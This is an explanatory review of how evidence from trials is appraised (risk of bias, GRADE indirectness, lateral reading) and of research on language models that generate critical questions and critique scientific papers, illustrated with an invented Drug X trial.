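# Language models in evidence appraisal and human checking of primary sources

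## Evidence appraisal and what it means to check a source

Evidence appraisal means judging how far a study supports a claim, for whom, and with what risk of error. Medicine has the most developed methods for it. Before a guideline panel recommends a drug, reviewers examine each trial for ways it could have gone wrong and record how much confidence the results deserve. Journalists, students and patients do the same thing less formally when they read about a scientific finding and wonder whether to believe it.

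Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can now do parts of this work. A user can paste in a trial report, or a single sentence about one, and ask what the investigators left out, whom they did not study and what counts against their conclusion. The model replies in seconds, much faster than the user could read the report. Many of the terms below distinguish getting such a reply from reading the report itself.

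### The Drug X example

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant about high blood pressure and is told, "Drug X prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure", with a reference to a trial. The trial enrolled 400 adults aged 40 to 65, excluded anyone with kidney disease, and measured blood pressure at 12 weeks. Blood pressure fell further on Drug X than in the comparison group, but the trial did not measure strokes.

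The trial report is the primary source, meaning the document that first reported the finding. A dataset or an official record can also be a primary source, but a press release about the trial and the assistant's summary are not. A source supports a claim when it states the same thing as the claim. The Drug X report does not support the assistant's sentence because it contains no result about strokes. Drug X may well prevent strokes, and a later trial may show that it does, but the cited report would still not support the sentence.

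A critical question is one whose answer could weaken the claim, such as "Did anyone count strokes?" A counter-claim is a statement that would contradict or limit the claim if true, such as "Drug X lowers blood pressure but does not change the stroke rate." A missing population is a group that the claim covers but the study left out or included in numbers too small to be useful. For example, a claim about "people with high blood pressure" covers a 78-year-old woman and a 50-year-old man with failing kidneys, but the trial included nobody like either of them.

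Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its measured result away from the truth. For example, if the nurses who took the blood pressure readings knew which patients were on Drug X and hoped it worked, their hopes might explain part of the recorded fall.

### How reviewers rate risk of bias

The usual tool for appraising randomised trials, where chance decides who gets which treatment, comes from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) presents the current version and defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. In its earlier tool, Cochrane had already stopped rating "quality", a vaguer notion that can include good practices, such as calculating the sample size in advance, that have no inherent connection to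 bias in the result.

Reviewers must work through all five of the tool's domains. The questions below condense the summary in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), and the last column applies them to Drug X.

| Domain | What reviewers ask | What trouble could look like in the Drug X trial |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Did chance decide the assignments, and did staff stay ignorant of the next one? | Clinic staff foresee the next assignment and steer sicker patients into the comparison group |
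| Deviations from intended interventions | Did patients or carers know the assignment, and did being in a trial change the treatment people received? | Patients who learn that they are not on Drug X obtain another blood-pressure drug |
| Missing outcome data | Do the investigators have results for nearly everyone they randomised? | Patients whose pressure stays high stop attending before week 12 |
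| Measurement of the outcome | Was the method sound and the same in both groups, and did assessors know the assignment? | Nurses repeat a high reading only when the patient is on Drug X |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the investigators follow an analysis plan that they fixed before seeing the results? | The team analyses the readings several ways and publishes the most flattering analysis |

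Within each domain reviewers answer "signalling questions", which are meant to be fairly factual. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, the short guide by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), gives their exact wording. One question is "Was the allocation sequence random?" Under the guide, reviewers should answer "no" if staff assigned patients by date of birth or by simple alternation, and usually "no information" if the trial's authors state only that they randomised. The other options are "yes", "probably yes" and "probably no". For missing data on a continuous outcome, the guide suggests that results from 95% of participants will often be enough. Blood pressure is a continuous outcome, so the Drug X investigators would want readings from about 380 of their 400 patients.

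An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement for the domain: low risk, some concerns, or high risk. Reviewers may overrule it if they give reasons. The overall rating is generally that of the worst domain, though some concerns in several domains can add up to high risk. The rating applies to one result, not the whole trial, because a trial can be flawed for one outcome and sound for another. For example, a nurse's expectations can influence a blood-pressure reading much more easily than a count of deaths.

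The tool excludes some familiar criticisms of trials. Sterne and colleagues left out funding source, and whether a trial ran at one centre or many, because they reasoned that any bias from these features would arise through the five domains. Manufacturer funding is therefore a reason to look harder at, say, the choice of analyses, but does not count as a bias by itself. The tool also does not assess whether a trial left out relevant populations. The Drug X trial could earn a low risk of bias in every domain and still leave the question about strokes unanswered.

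The ratings also depend on who makes them. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a study in which experienced reviewers using the tool reached a kappa of 0.16. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. This matters for testing models because researchers score them against a reference standard, a set of judgements that usually comes from expert consensus. If experts often disagree, a model that departs from the standard may be wrong, or may have made a judgement that some experts would defend.

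### GRADE and indirect evidence

A different system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), covers whether a sound result answers the question somebody is asking. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*). Reviewers rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one level for each problem and by two for a very serious one. The problems are risk of bias, results that conflict across studies, imprecision (too few participants or events), signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and indirectness (a mismatch between the evidence and the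 question being asked).

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence in population, treatment, comparison or outcome. The Drug X claim has two obvious mismatches, because it covers people whom the investigators did not enrol and names an outcome they did not measure. Guyatt and colleagues give these two mismatches different weight.

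Differences in age or in other illnesses, such as kidney disease, seldom justify a lower rating, they argue, because a treatment's relative effect tends to be similar across groups of patients. The starting risk does vary, and the absolute benefit varies with it. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues, a treatment with a risk ratio of 0.75 multiplies a patient's risk by 0.75, so it reduces a risk of 80% to 60% and a risk of 20% to 15%. The absolute benefit is 20 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second, although the relative effect is the same. If Drug X did prevent strokes, older patients with a higher risk of stroke might gain more from it than the people in the trial.

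A population missing from the trials matters when there is some reason to think that the treatment works differently in it. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variant took over, and laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised it poorly. Guyatt and colleagues recount that a guideline panel strongly recommended against the drugs, without any new trials, because patients now had a different variant. Without data from the missing group, reviewers can't test directly whether the treatment works differently and have to reason from biology or from similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues call less secure. They also warn against the opposite mistake of declaring that there is "no evidence" for children when there is usable evidence from adults.

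The unmeasured outcome is the more serious problem for Drug X. Blood pressure here is a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcomes patients care about. MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, a help page that reproduces GRADE guidance, lists it as a surrogate for stroke, heart attack and cardiovascular death. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* gives an understandable reason for using surrogates: the important outcomes may be rare or slow to appear. Among 400 middle-aged adults followed for 12 weeks, there might be hardly any strokes. But Guyatt and colleagues consider rating down for a surrogate likely, because treatments that improve one have so often proved disappointing when investigators measured the outcomes that matter to patients.

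They describe a real case much like Drug X. Reviewers wanted to know which of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve better prevented symptoms of heart failure over the long term. They found six randomised trials with 458 patients, but none had recorded long-term symptoms. The investigators had instead measured valve area at 30 months. The reviewers inferred symptoms from valve area and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low because it was indirect and the estimates were imprecise and inconsistent.

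By these rules, the evidence that Drug X prevents strokes would start with a rating of high and drop one or two levels because the trial used a surrogate, even before anyone considered the trial's size. The same rules help show which criticisms matter most. A model could produce a long, accurate list of the groups absent from the trial, but the use of a surrogate instead of a count of strokes weakens the claim far more.

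### Lateral reading

Everything so far requires the reader to have the study in front of them. Lateral reading is a different skill, which involves leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and whoever is behind it.

The term "lateral reading" comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017), a study in which 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. In one task they compared articles on bullying from two American bodies with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, is a splinter group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the soundness of their conclusions about the College's site, fact checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. The historians and students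 tended to read vertically, which means they stayed on the site and judged it by what they found there, including its official-looking logo. One fact checker left after eight seconds to look up the organisation.

After a minute and twenty seconds he returned to the College's article and began reading the abstract, by then knowing whose it was. An essay in Education Week (2021) describes the habit as a filter and says fact checkers go back to the original site only after it has passed. In both accounts, lateral reading comes before reading the document and helps the reader decide whether and how to read it.

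Lateral reading would do little to catch the error about Drug X. If the trial appeared in a respected journal and its investigators have good reputations, a lateral reader would find nothing wrong, because the error is a mismatch between the assistant's sentence and the report's account of what the investigators measured. A search could turn up the mismatch if other people have pointed it out, but the direct way to find it is to read the report.

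Language models can also help with lateral reading. *ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) describes a tool that takes a piece of text, has a model write five questions about it, searches Bing for each one, and composes short answers with citations. The model is told to write questions "not answered by the text". That makes sense for a dubious web page, but it would poorly serve a user who pasted in the Drug X trial report, because the text does answer the question of what the investigators measured. Zhang and Pradeep report positive feedback from a pilot and say that showing the tool's usefulness would take a large study with a control group.

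### Four acts that people call verification

A user who says "I verified it" about the Drug X sentence could mean any of four things.

The user may have seen a citation under the sentence, which shows only that the assistant attached a reference, not what the document contains. Or the user may have asked the model whether it was sure. The model may repeat or withdraw the claim, but unless the system retrieves the trial report at that point, the user still has no information from the trial itself.

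Opening the source means following the reference to the document. The reader can then compare the claim with the document, but may not do so. Someone could open the Drug X report, see "hypertension" in the title and a favourable result in the abstract, and close the tab satisfied. Researchers can measure how often people open sources at all by counting clicks, though a click is weak evidence of what the person read.

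Only comparing the claim with the passage counts as checking in the strict sense. The user finds the outcome and participants described in the paper and compares them with the assistant's sentence. The assistant wrote "strokes" where the paper has "blood pressure at 12 weeks", and "people with high blood pressure" where the paper has "adults aged 40 to 65" and a line about kidney disease. Cochrane reviewers do a formal version of this, and Higgins and colleagues advise them to support their answers with brief quotations from the study report wherever possible. Sometimes the report is not enough. To see whether investigators picked their most flattering analysis, a checker also needs the trial protocol or the registry entry, which show what they planned.

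Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A user who believes the Drug X sentence and passes it on has over-relied. If the sentence had been right, the user would have been just as careless but would not have over-relied. A user can also over-rely after opening the source, as the reader who stopped at the abstract did. An escaped error is a model's error that remains after a person has finished checking. For example, an error escapes when an editor compares the sentence with the report, misses the difference between strokes and blood pressure, and prints the sentence in a patient leaflet.

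Anyone who wants to use language models in this work needs to know whether the models produce good questions and criticisms, and whether the people who receive them still go to the source. A good answer to one does not settle the other. A model might respond to the Drug X claim with the right question, whether anyone counted strokes, and the user might put that question back to the model and never open the trial. Another user might read the whole report because a clumsy question irritated them. The same distinction applies to provocations, short AI-generated critiques or alternatives shown beside an AI suggestion to make the user think again. Experts can grade a provocation's content without involving users, but finding out whether it sends anyone to the primary source requires observing what people do.

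## How language models generate critical questions

Most systems that write critical questions draw on a theory of everyday argument. Its standard reference is the book *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, which catalogues common forms of argument and the questions used to test each one.

### Walton's argumentation schemes

An argumentation scheme is a template for an argument, with premises, a conclusion and a set of standard critical questions. A reader applies it by filling in the blanks from what a speaker said. These arguments are defeasible, which means it can be reasonable to accept the conclusion for now and drop it later in light of new information. The reader uses the critical questions to decide where to look for that information.

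*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates two schemes with arguments about sunscreen. In the first, a speaker who went without sunscreen yesterday and was fine concludes that you don't need it today. This is an argument from analogy, so the critical questions are whether today's weather will resemble yesterday's and whether your skin is like the speaker's. If the speaker instead reports that Dr Smith considers sunscreen unnecessary in May, the argument is from expert opinion, and the questions are whether Dr Smith knows about skin care, what exactly he said and whether other experts agree.

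The assistant's sentence about Drug X fits at least two schemes. It is an argument from expert opinion because the assistant attaches a reference, inviting the reader to rely on the trial's investigators. It also depends on an unstated argument from cause to effect, which has the form "generally, if A happens, B happens; here A happens; so B will happen". A is a fall in blood pressure and B is fewer strokes. The table condenses the standard questions listed in *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) and fills them in for Drug X.

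| Scheme | Standard question | Question about Drug X |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Is the source a real expert in the field? | Do the investigators know how to treat high blood pressure? |
| Expert opinion | Did the expert really assert this? | Did the investigators really state that Drug X prevents strokes? |
| Expert opinion | Is there a quotation, or a reference that someone can check? | Does the trial report contain a passage about strokes? |
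| Expert opinion | Could a paraphrase have lost important qualifications? | Has the assistant left out limits on who took part? |
| Expert opinion | Does the claim fit what other experts and other evidence indicate? | Have other trials of Drug X found fewer strokes? |
| Cause to effect | How strong is the generalisation that A leads to B? | When a drug lowers blood pressure, how reliably do strokes fall? |
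| Cause to effect | Could something interfere with B in this case? | Could a side effect of Drug X cancel the benefit? |

Some of these questions are much more useful than others. The one about the investigators' expertise will probably get a reassuring yes and leave the error in place. Asking whether they really stated that Drug X prevents strokes exposes the error, and the sure way to answer is to open the report. The first cause-to-effect question leads to the problem of surrogates, the main reason GRADE reviewers would lower their confidence in the claim. Another of Walton's schemes, the argument from example, works better for the missing population. Its questions include whether the example is typical, which here means asking whether 400 adults aged 40 to 65 with no kidney disease are typical of everyone with high blood pressure.

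### From a text to three questions

Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, turn this procedure into a series of prompts to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They built the system for debate speeches, but a longer version of the Drug X answer can illustrate the steps: "A trial found that Drug X lowers blood pressure. High blood pressure causes strokes, so Drug X prevents them."

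The system receives the text and the names of the schemes in it. Annotators had supplied those names for the debate speeches. Nobody would have labelled the Drug X answer, so a system would also have to recognise its schemes, which adds another chance of error.

Next, the system gives the model the definition of each scheme and has it fill in the template from the text, which for Drug X means finding A and B. It then supplies Walton's questions for the scheme and asks the model to adapt them to the extracted argument. If this produces too few candidates, the model writes three more without a template. Finally, the system opens a new conversation containing only the original text and the candidates, and the model picks the three most helpful.

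A mistake at one step carries over to the next. Zhou and colleagues found that the model tended to invent material when it received more than two scheme templates at once. Four of the schemes in their data had no published definition, and most of the invalid questions came from these schemes. When the researchers stopped supplying guessed definitions, the share of useful questions on the practice texts rose from 68.3% to 72.2%.

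However, a plain request for critical questions, with no pipeline, had already reached 72.0%. The pipeline cut the share of bad questions from 17.7% to 11.7%, but the share the automatic scoring could not classify rose by almost the same amount. Zhou and colleagues may have removed bad questions or replaced them with questions the scoring could not classify.

### The 2024 feasibility study

In 2024, Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed the task of generating critical questions and tried it on 21 speeches from the 2016 US election debates and the BBC's *Moral Maze*. They asked two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, for critical questions and read the 495 candidates they got.

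They rejected 187 of the generated questions as irrelevant to the speech. Of these, 66 were so general that they would fit any argument ("What assumptions is the argument making?"), 50 introduced a new concept and 46 challenged a position the speaker did not hold. The other 25 had different faults, and many were not questions at all. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt reduced Zephyr's share of relevant questions from 68% to 29%, largely because the model began to produce generic ones.

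A relevant question passed the test if an answer to it could make one of the speech's arguments less acceptable. Only 137 of the original 495 questions (28%) passed. That percentage is probably a little low, because Calvo Figueras and Agerri set aside 117 relevant questions that matched none of the arguments annotators had marked in the speeches, and some of those may have been good.

The study also compared the kinds of questions that the two models and Walton's templates produce. About 16% of the models' valid questions were about the meaning of a term, which the templates never cover. Questions about possible exceptions made up 18% of the template questions but only 3% of the models'. This gap is worrying for evidence appraisal, because a population missing from the evidence is a possible exception to the claim. However, the sample was a small set of political speeches and both models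 are long obsolete, so newer models may not have the same gap.

### The 2025 benchmark

The same two researchers then built a much larger test. It has 220 texts, mostly about politics, airline policy and the economy, and 4,976 questions about them. Some of the questions came from Walton's templates and some from Llama 3, a later open model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled them, starting from one prompt: "Can this question be used to undermine the arguments given in the intervention?" ("Intervention" is the benchmark's word for a speech or post.)

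A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. It is unhelpful if it is valid but unlikely to challenge anything, for example because the answer is common sense. It is invalid if it rests on bad reasoning, is unrelated to the text, introduces a new concept, would fit any text, or criticises nothing. In the annotators' last practice round, their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.54). They labelled 61% of the questions in the full set useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid.

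These rules suit debates better than evidence appraisal. "Did the trial include anyone with kidney disease?" is a good question about Drug X, but an annotator could reject it for introducing a new concept because the assistant's sentence does not mention kidneys. Calvo Figueras and Agerri also instructed the models to avoid new concepts. A model could still generate a question about whether the claim holds for everyone with high blood pressure, but naming the group most likely to be an exception would go against the instruction.

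Scoring a model on the benchmark requires labelling questions that no annotator has seen. Having another model apply the labels directly produced close to chance agreement with human judgement, with a kappa no higher than 0.1. Calvo Figueras and Agerri therefore compare each new question with the labelled reference questions for the same text. If a reference question asks for the same information, the new question takes its label.

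Two methods match each new question to the labelled reference questions. The first converts every question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. The new question takes the label of the most similar reference question if their similarity exceeds 0.65. The second uses a language model to judge whether any reference question requests the same information. Agreement with a human matcher reached a kappa of 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.40 for cosine similarity.

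If a generated question matches no reference question, it gets the label "not able to evaluate", and the benchmark counts it as not useful. For example, a model that asks whether a 12-week trial was long enough to see any strokes gets no credit for this good question if no reference question concerns the trial's length. With the original references, both methods left about 35% of questions unmatched. Calvo Figueras and Agerri then added 1,326 questions that people had already judged, from a competition on the same texts. They estimate that the scoring now misses about 5% of the useful questions.

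Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested 11 models on 34 texts. Each model had to write three questions per text, with instructions but no examples. The scores are the percentage of questions that counted as useful. The middle column averages three scoring methods (cosine similarity, matching by Claude, and matching by a small Google model). The last column shows the result with Claude as the matcher, which they consider the most reliable method.

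| Model | Average score | Score with Claude as matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| o4-mini | 54.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 52.0 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 51.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 41.8 | 36.2 |

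Even the best models wrote a useful question only a little more than half the time. Larger versions beat smaller ones within each family, but the top models score close together, and their ranking depends on the scoring method. The texts were also hard, because Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose those with the most even mix of labels for the test set, where only 43% of the original reference questions were useful. All 11 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

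### The 2025 shared task

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition that supplied the extra questions. Thirteen teams took part, and each system wrote three questions for each of the same 34 test texts, or 102 questions per system. The organisers scored the questions by cosine similarity, then hand-labelled the unmatched ones in each team's best run.

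A team from ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research institute, won, with 67.6% of its questions judged useful. The next three teams scored 62.7%, 59.8% and 58.8%, and the last scored 38.2%. The organisers' two baselines, plain prompts to open models, scored 52.9% and 44.1%. The winner had 69 useful questions and the runner-up 64, so their order could easily reverse on another set of 34 texts.

Hand labelling decided the contest. The winner scored 50.0% on the automatic measure and the runner-up 61.8%, but the organisers then checked the questions that had matched no reference and found 18 more useful ones from the winner and one more from the runner-up. *COGNAC at CQs-Gen 2025* (Islam, Erana and Finlayson, 2025) describes the runner-up, which gave GPT-4o-mini labelled questions from similar practice texts. These examples may have encouraged it to write questions close to the references. The system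 scored 83% on the practice texts and 63% on the test. Islam and colleagues suggest that relying on the practice set limited how well it generalised.

#### The questioner and the judge

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which has two parts. A "questioner" model writes eight candidate questions, four with the text's argumentation schemes in the prompt and four without. A "judge" model then selects three. The judge is prompted to be strict and sceptical, and to treat repetition among the candidates as a sign that a question is important. Favero and colleagues present the framework as intended for small open models that could run on a student's laptop, but the winning run used GPT-4o in both roles. It scored 50.0% on the automatic measure, against 36.3% for their run with two small models.

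With the small models on practice texts, three questions picked at random from the eight were useful 55.9% of the time. The judge's picks were useful 59.3% of the time, a gain of 3.4 points. An ideal selector that could see the labels would have reached 93.5%. The questioner nearly always wrote three useful questions among its eight, but the judge often failed to pick them. The practice texts make the task look easier than it would be elsewhere, because about two-thirds of their reference questions are useful. Still, improving how questions are chosen seems more promising than improving how they are written.

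#### What reranking added elsewhere

Other teams also generated more questions than they needed and then ranked them. Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025), in *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, had two open models write three questions each and trained a small classifier to choose among the six. On the automatic score, the system got 0.52 with this reranking and 0.49 without it, a difference of three questions. They report 0.57 with reranking, but that figure includes labels that the organisers added by hand, while the 0.49 does not. The version without reranking also lacked the second model, so reranking may not explain even the three-question difference. A second classifier, trained on less data, scored 0.48.

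Calvo Figueras and colleagues write that every team that used classification or ranking reported an improvement. In *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025*, El Baff, Opitz and Diallo (2025) compared several model-based methods for evaluating the candidate questions and found that the choice of method made no difference. Reranking probably helps a little, but the gains in these experiments are small enough that the choice of texts or scoring method could account for some of them.

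Several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. The evidence on Walton's schemes is mixed. The organisers count three of the top four teams, including the runner-up, as having benefited from them. But the runner-up's best system did not use scheme descriptions, and Islam and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from adding them to that system. Kanadan and colleagues dropped the schemes because the questions became rigid. In the winning team's experiments, prompts with schemes did slightly worse than prompts without them. A mixture of the two did best, scoring 62.4% against 57.7% for prompts without schemes. Schemes help a model generate questions it would otherwise miss, but they also seem to keep it from generating questions they don't cover.

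### Questions for readers of the news

In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs to compare search systems, held a Lateral Reading Track. The track started from the reader's needs rather than the structure of an argument, and used 50 news articles about widely discussed events of 2021 and 2022. For each article, systems had to write ten questions, ranked by importance, that would help a reader decide whether to trust the article. In a second task, systems searched a large collection of web pages for documents that would answer the questions.

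TREC's rules reflect how people search. The instructions reproduced with its baseline system limited each question to 120 characters and required it to make sense to someone who had not seen the article and to have an answer that a single web page could plausibly contain. In *TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track Assessing Instructions*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2024) had assessors suggest their own questions for an article and then judge how helpful the systems' questions would be to a member of the public. The scale in TREC's *2024 Lateral Reading Track* (2025) runs from −1 for a flawed question to 4 for an excellent one, with a separate mark for redundancy. An excellent question therefore scores higher than an acceptable one, whereas the critical-questions benchmark scores all useful questions equally.

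The organisers' worked example resembles the Drug X case. In 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Bret Stephens cited a Cochrane review to argue that mask mandates had done nothing during the pandemic. The ten sample questions include whether Cochrane is reliable, whether it published a study with that finding, whether the review's lead author is an expert, and what Stephens's politics are. The organisers expect readers who pursue these questions to learn that the column misinterpreted the review, which was inconclusive about whether efforts to encourage mask wearing worked.

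But the order of the questions matters, because a reader might stop at the top-ranked one, which is whether Cochrane's reviews are reliable. That reader would learn that the reviews have an excellent reputation and might trust the column more. The second question, about what the study found, leads the reader to the error, but a search could return the column's own version of the finding. The reader would need the review itself to see the difference.

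Both tasks were difficult for the participating systems. The track has ended, and TREC (2024) names the 2025 DRAGUN track (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News) as its successor.

None of these evaluations measured whether people who received the questions tried to answer them, opened a source or changed their minds. In the benchmark and the shared task, people judged whether a question could undermine an argument, and at TREC they judged how much it would help an imagined reader. A score of 67.6% means that judges approved of about two in three questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave the effect on human thinking to future work.

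### Are questions safer than answers?

Critical questions are appealing partly because they seem to avoid a well-known weakness of language models. In their 2024 paper, Calvo Figueras and Agerri point out that models have outdated knowledge and make things up, and that people often disagree about what is true. A model needs facts to write counter-claims, and it may get them wrong, but to write questions it only needs to understand the text it is given. Kanadan and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can rely on these models for factual counterarguments, but that asking about a hidden assumption or missing evidence takes no factual knowledge.

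Suppose a model responds to the Drug X claim with "A 2021 trial found that Drug X doubled the risk of stroke", but no such trial exists. A patient who believes it might stop taking a drug that works. The question "Did anyone count strokes?" carries no such risk, because it isn't true or false. A model could also write it without knowing anything about Drug X. If the investigators did count strokes, the reader has lost a few minutes checking.

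Many questions contain assertions. "Why did the investigators leave their stroke results out of the report?" presupposes that the investigators had stroke results and withheld them. If they never measured strokes, the question falsely implies that they concealed data. A reader who never opens the report could believe this accusation, and could easily fail to notice that it is one because it is phrased as a question.

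Models sometimes write questions that criticise positions the speaker does not hold, as 46 of the 495 candidate questions did in the 2024 study. The benchmark paper describes a later case. Donald Trump had said in a debate that the best person in his opponent's campaign was the mainstream media, meaning that journalists were on her side. A model asked for examples of how the media had influenced the "best person in her campaign", as if he had meant a member of her staff.

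The annotators labelled the question invalid. Prometheus 2, a small model for grading other models' output, labelled it useful and repeated the misreading in its explanation. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same pattern in many of its errors. When one model checks another's questions, it can therefore make the same mistake as the model that wrote them. A stronger judge would presumably do better, but the safety of the questions would then depend on how well the judge understands the text.

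A question with no false assumptions can also do harm by drawing attention away from the real flaw. "Who paid for the Drug X trial?" is a reasonable question, but a reader could spend twenty minutes on it, find that a public agency paid, and trust the claim about strokes more than before. The same could happen with questions about the number of participants or the journal's reputation. Unlike an invented counter-claim, which the reader can look up and refute, such a question contains nothing to refute, and pursuing it is what a careful reader is supposed to do.

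The benchmark's scores would not show this. Each useful question earns a third of a point, whether or not the set of three includes the one that matters most. A system could get full marks for asking about funding, sample size and the journal, if annotators accepted all three, without ever mentioning that the investigators did not count strokes. Formulaic questions can also score well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, though its questions were among the least varied and relied heavily on one pattern, "What evidence supports the claim that…?" For Drug X, that pattern produces a fair question, but the assistant has already cited the trial as an answer. A reader who accepts that answer is no closer to finding out that the trial did not measure strokes.

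## How well models find weaknesses in scientific studies

A model's criticism of a study can be wrong. For example, it may say that the investigators did not count strokes when they did. Researchers test models' criticisms in two main ways. They ask experts to judge the criticisms a model has made, or they give the model a paper with a known error and check whether it finds the error. Models have done well when experts judged their criticisms, sometimes better than human reviewers, but much less well at finding known errors.

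Nearly all of this work uses the model as a peer reviewer, a specialist who assesses a manuscript for a journal. Unlike Cochrane reviewers, who work through a fixed list of domains, a peer reviewer has to decide what to criticise, which is much of the difficulty.

### The Nature-family reviewer study

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and only 14 were in the health sciences. The journals had published the peer reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their manuscripts online before review, so models could assess the same version the human reviewers saw.

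The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, run commands and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites to keep the models from finding the published reviews. Each model wrote at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

Kim and colleagues split the human reviews into single criticisms too. An expert in the paper's subfield then put every criticism through three tests in order:

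1. Is it correct? The problem has to exist in the paper, and the reviewer has to state it clearly. "The Drug X trial had no comparison group" would fail here.
2. Is it significant? Only correct criticisms reach this test, which has three levels. A complaint about a typo would be marginal, while the lack of any stroke results would be significant.
3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence? This test applies only to criticisms that are correct and at least marginally significant. A reviewer could pass it by quoting the list of outcomes from the trial report.

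The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, reached the top level of significance and had enough evidence. For comparison, the experts also picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The figures are averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence (%) | Passed all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
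| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by 11.6 percentage points on the papers that both reviewed (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

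The models were also wrong more often than the top-rated human. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the human's. If these failures were independent, a list of five criticisms from GPT-5.2 would have a roughly even chance of containing at least one. GPT-5.2 still did better overall because its correct criticisms were more often important.

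That advantage depends on the ratings of significance, the hardest judgement in the study. A second expert rated 908 of the criticisms, and the pairs of experts agreed on 86% of the ratings for correctness and 88% for evidence, but only 60% for significance. Kappa was low for all three (0.28, 0.12 and 0.31), partly because it falls when nearly every rating is the same. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, but it is still only 0.44 for significance. The evidence scores may also favour the models, because their instructions required quotations and the human reviewers were not given the same instructions.

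The percentages also don't account for the number of criticisms in each review. Human reviews averaged nearly nine, compared with about four for AI reviews. In the pooled ratings, 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans passed all three tests, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. An author would have learned about twice as much from the best human review, but would also have had to read more weak criticisms.

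Kim and colleagues regard the five-item limit as a handicap for the models, but it could just as easily help them, because a reviewer who may make only five points will drop the weakest. They later raised the limit from five criticisms to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4. Its average list grew from 3.6 to 7.4 items, and the share of items that passed all three tests stayed around 95%. This is some evidence that the limit had not helped the models, although another model did the rating.

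### Asking several models

About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Experts judged 82% of these correct, almost the same share as for the AI criticisms that humans had also made. The criticisms that only the AI made were somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

A second model reviewer adds less than a second human reviewer. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another. When two different models wrote the reviews, 21% of the pairs made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% when two humans wrote them.

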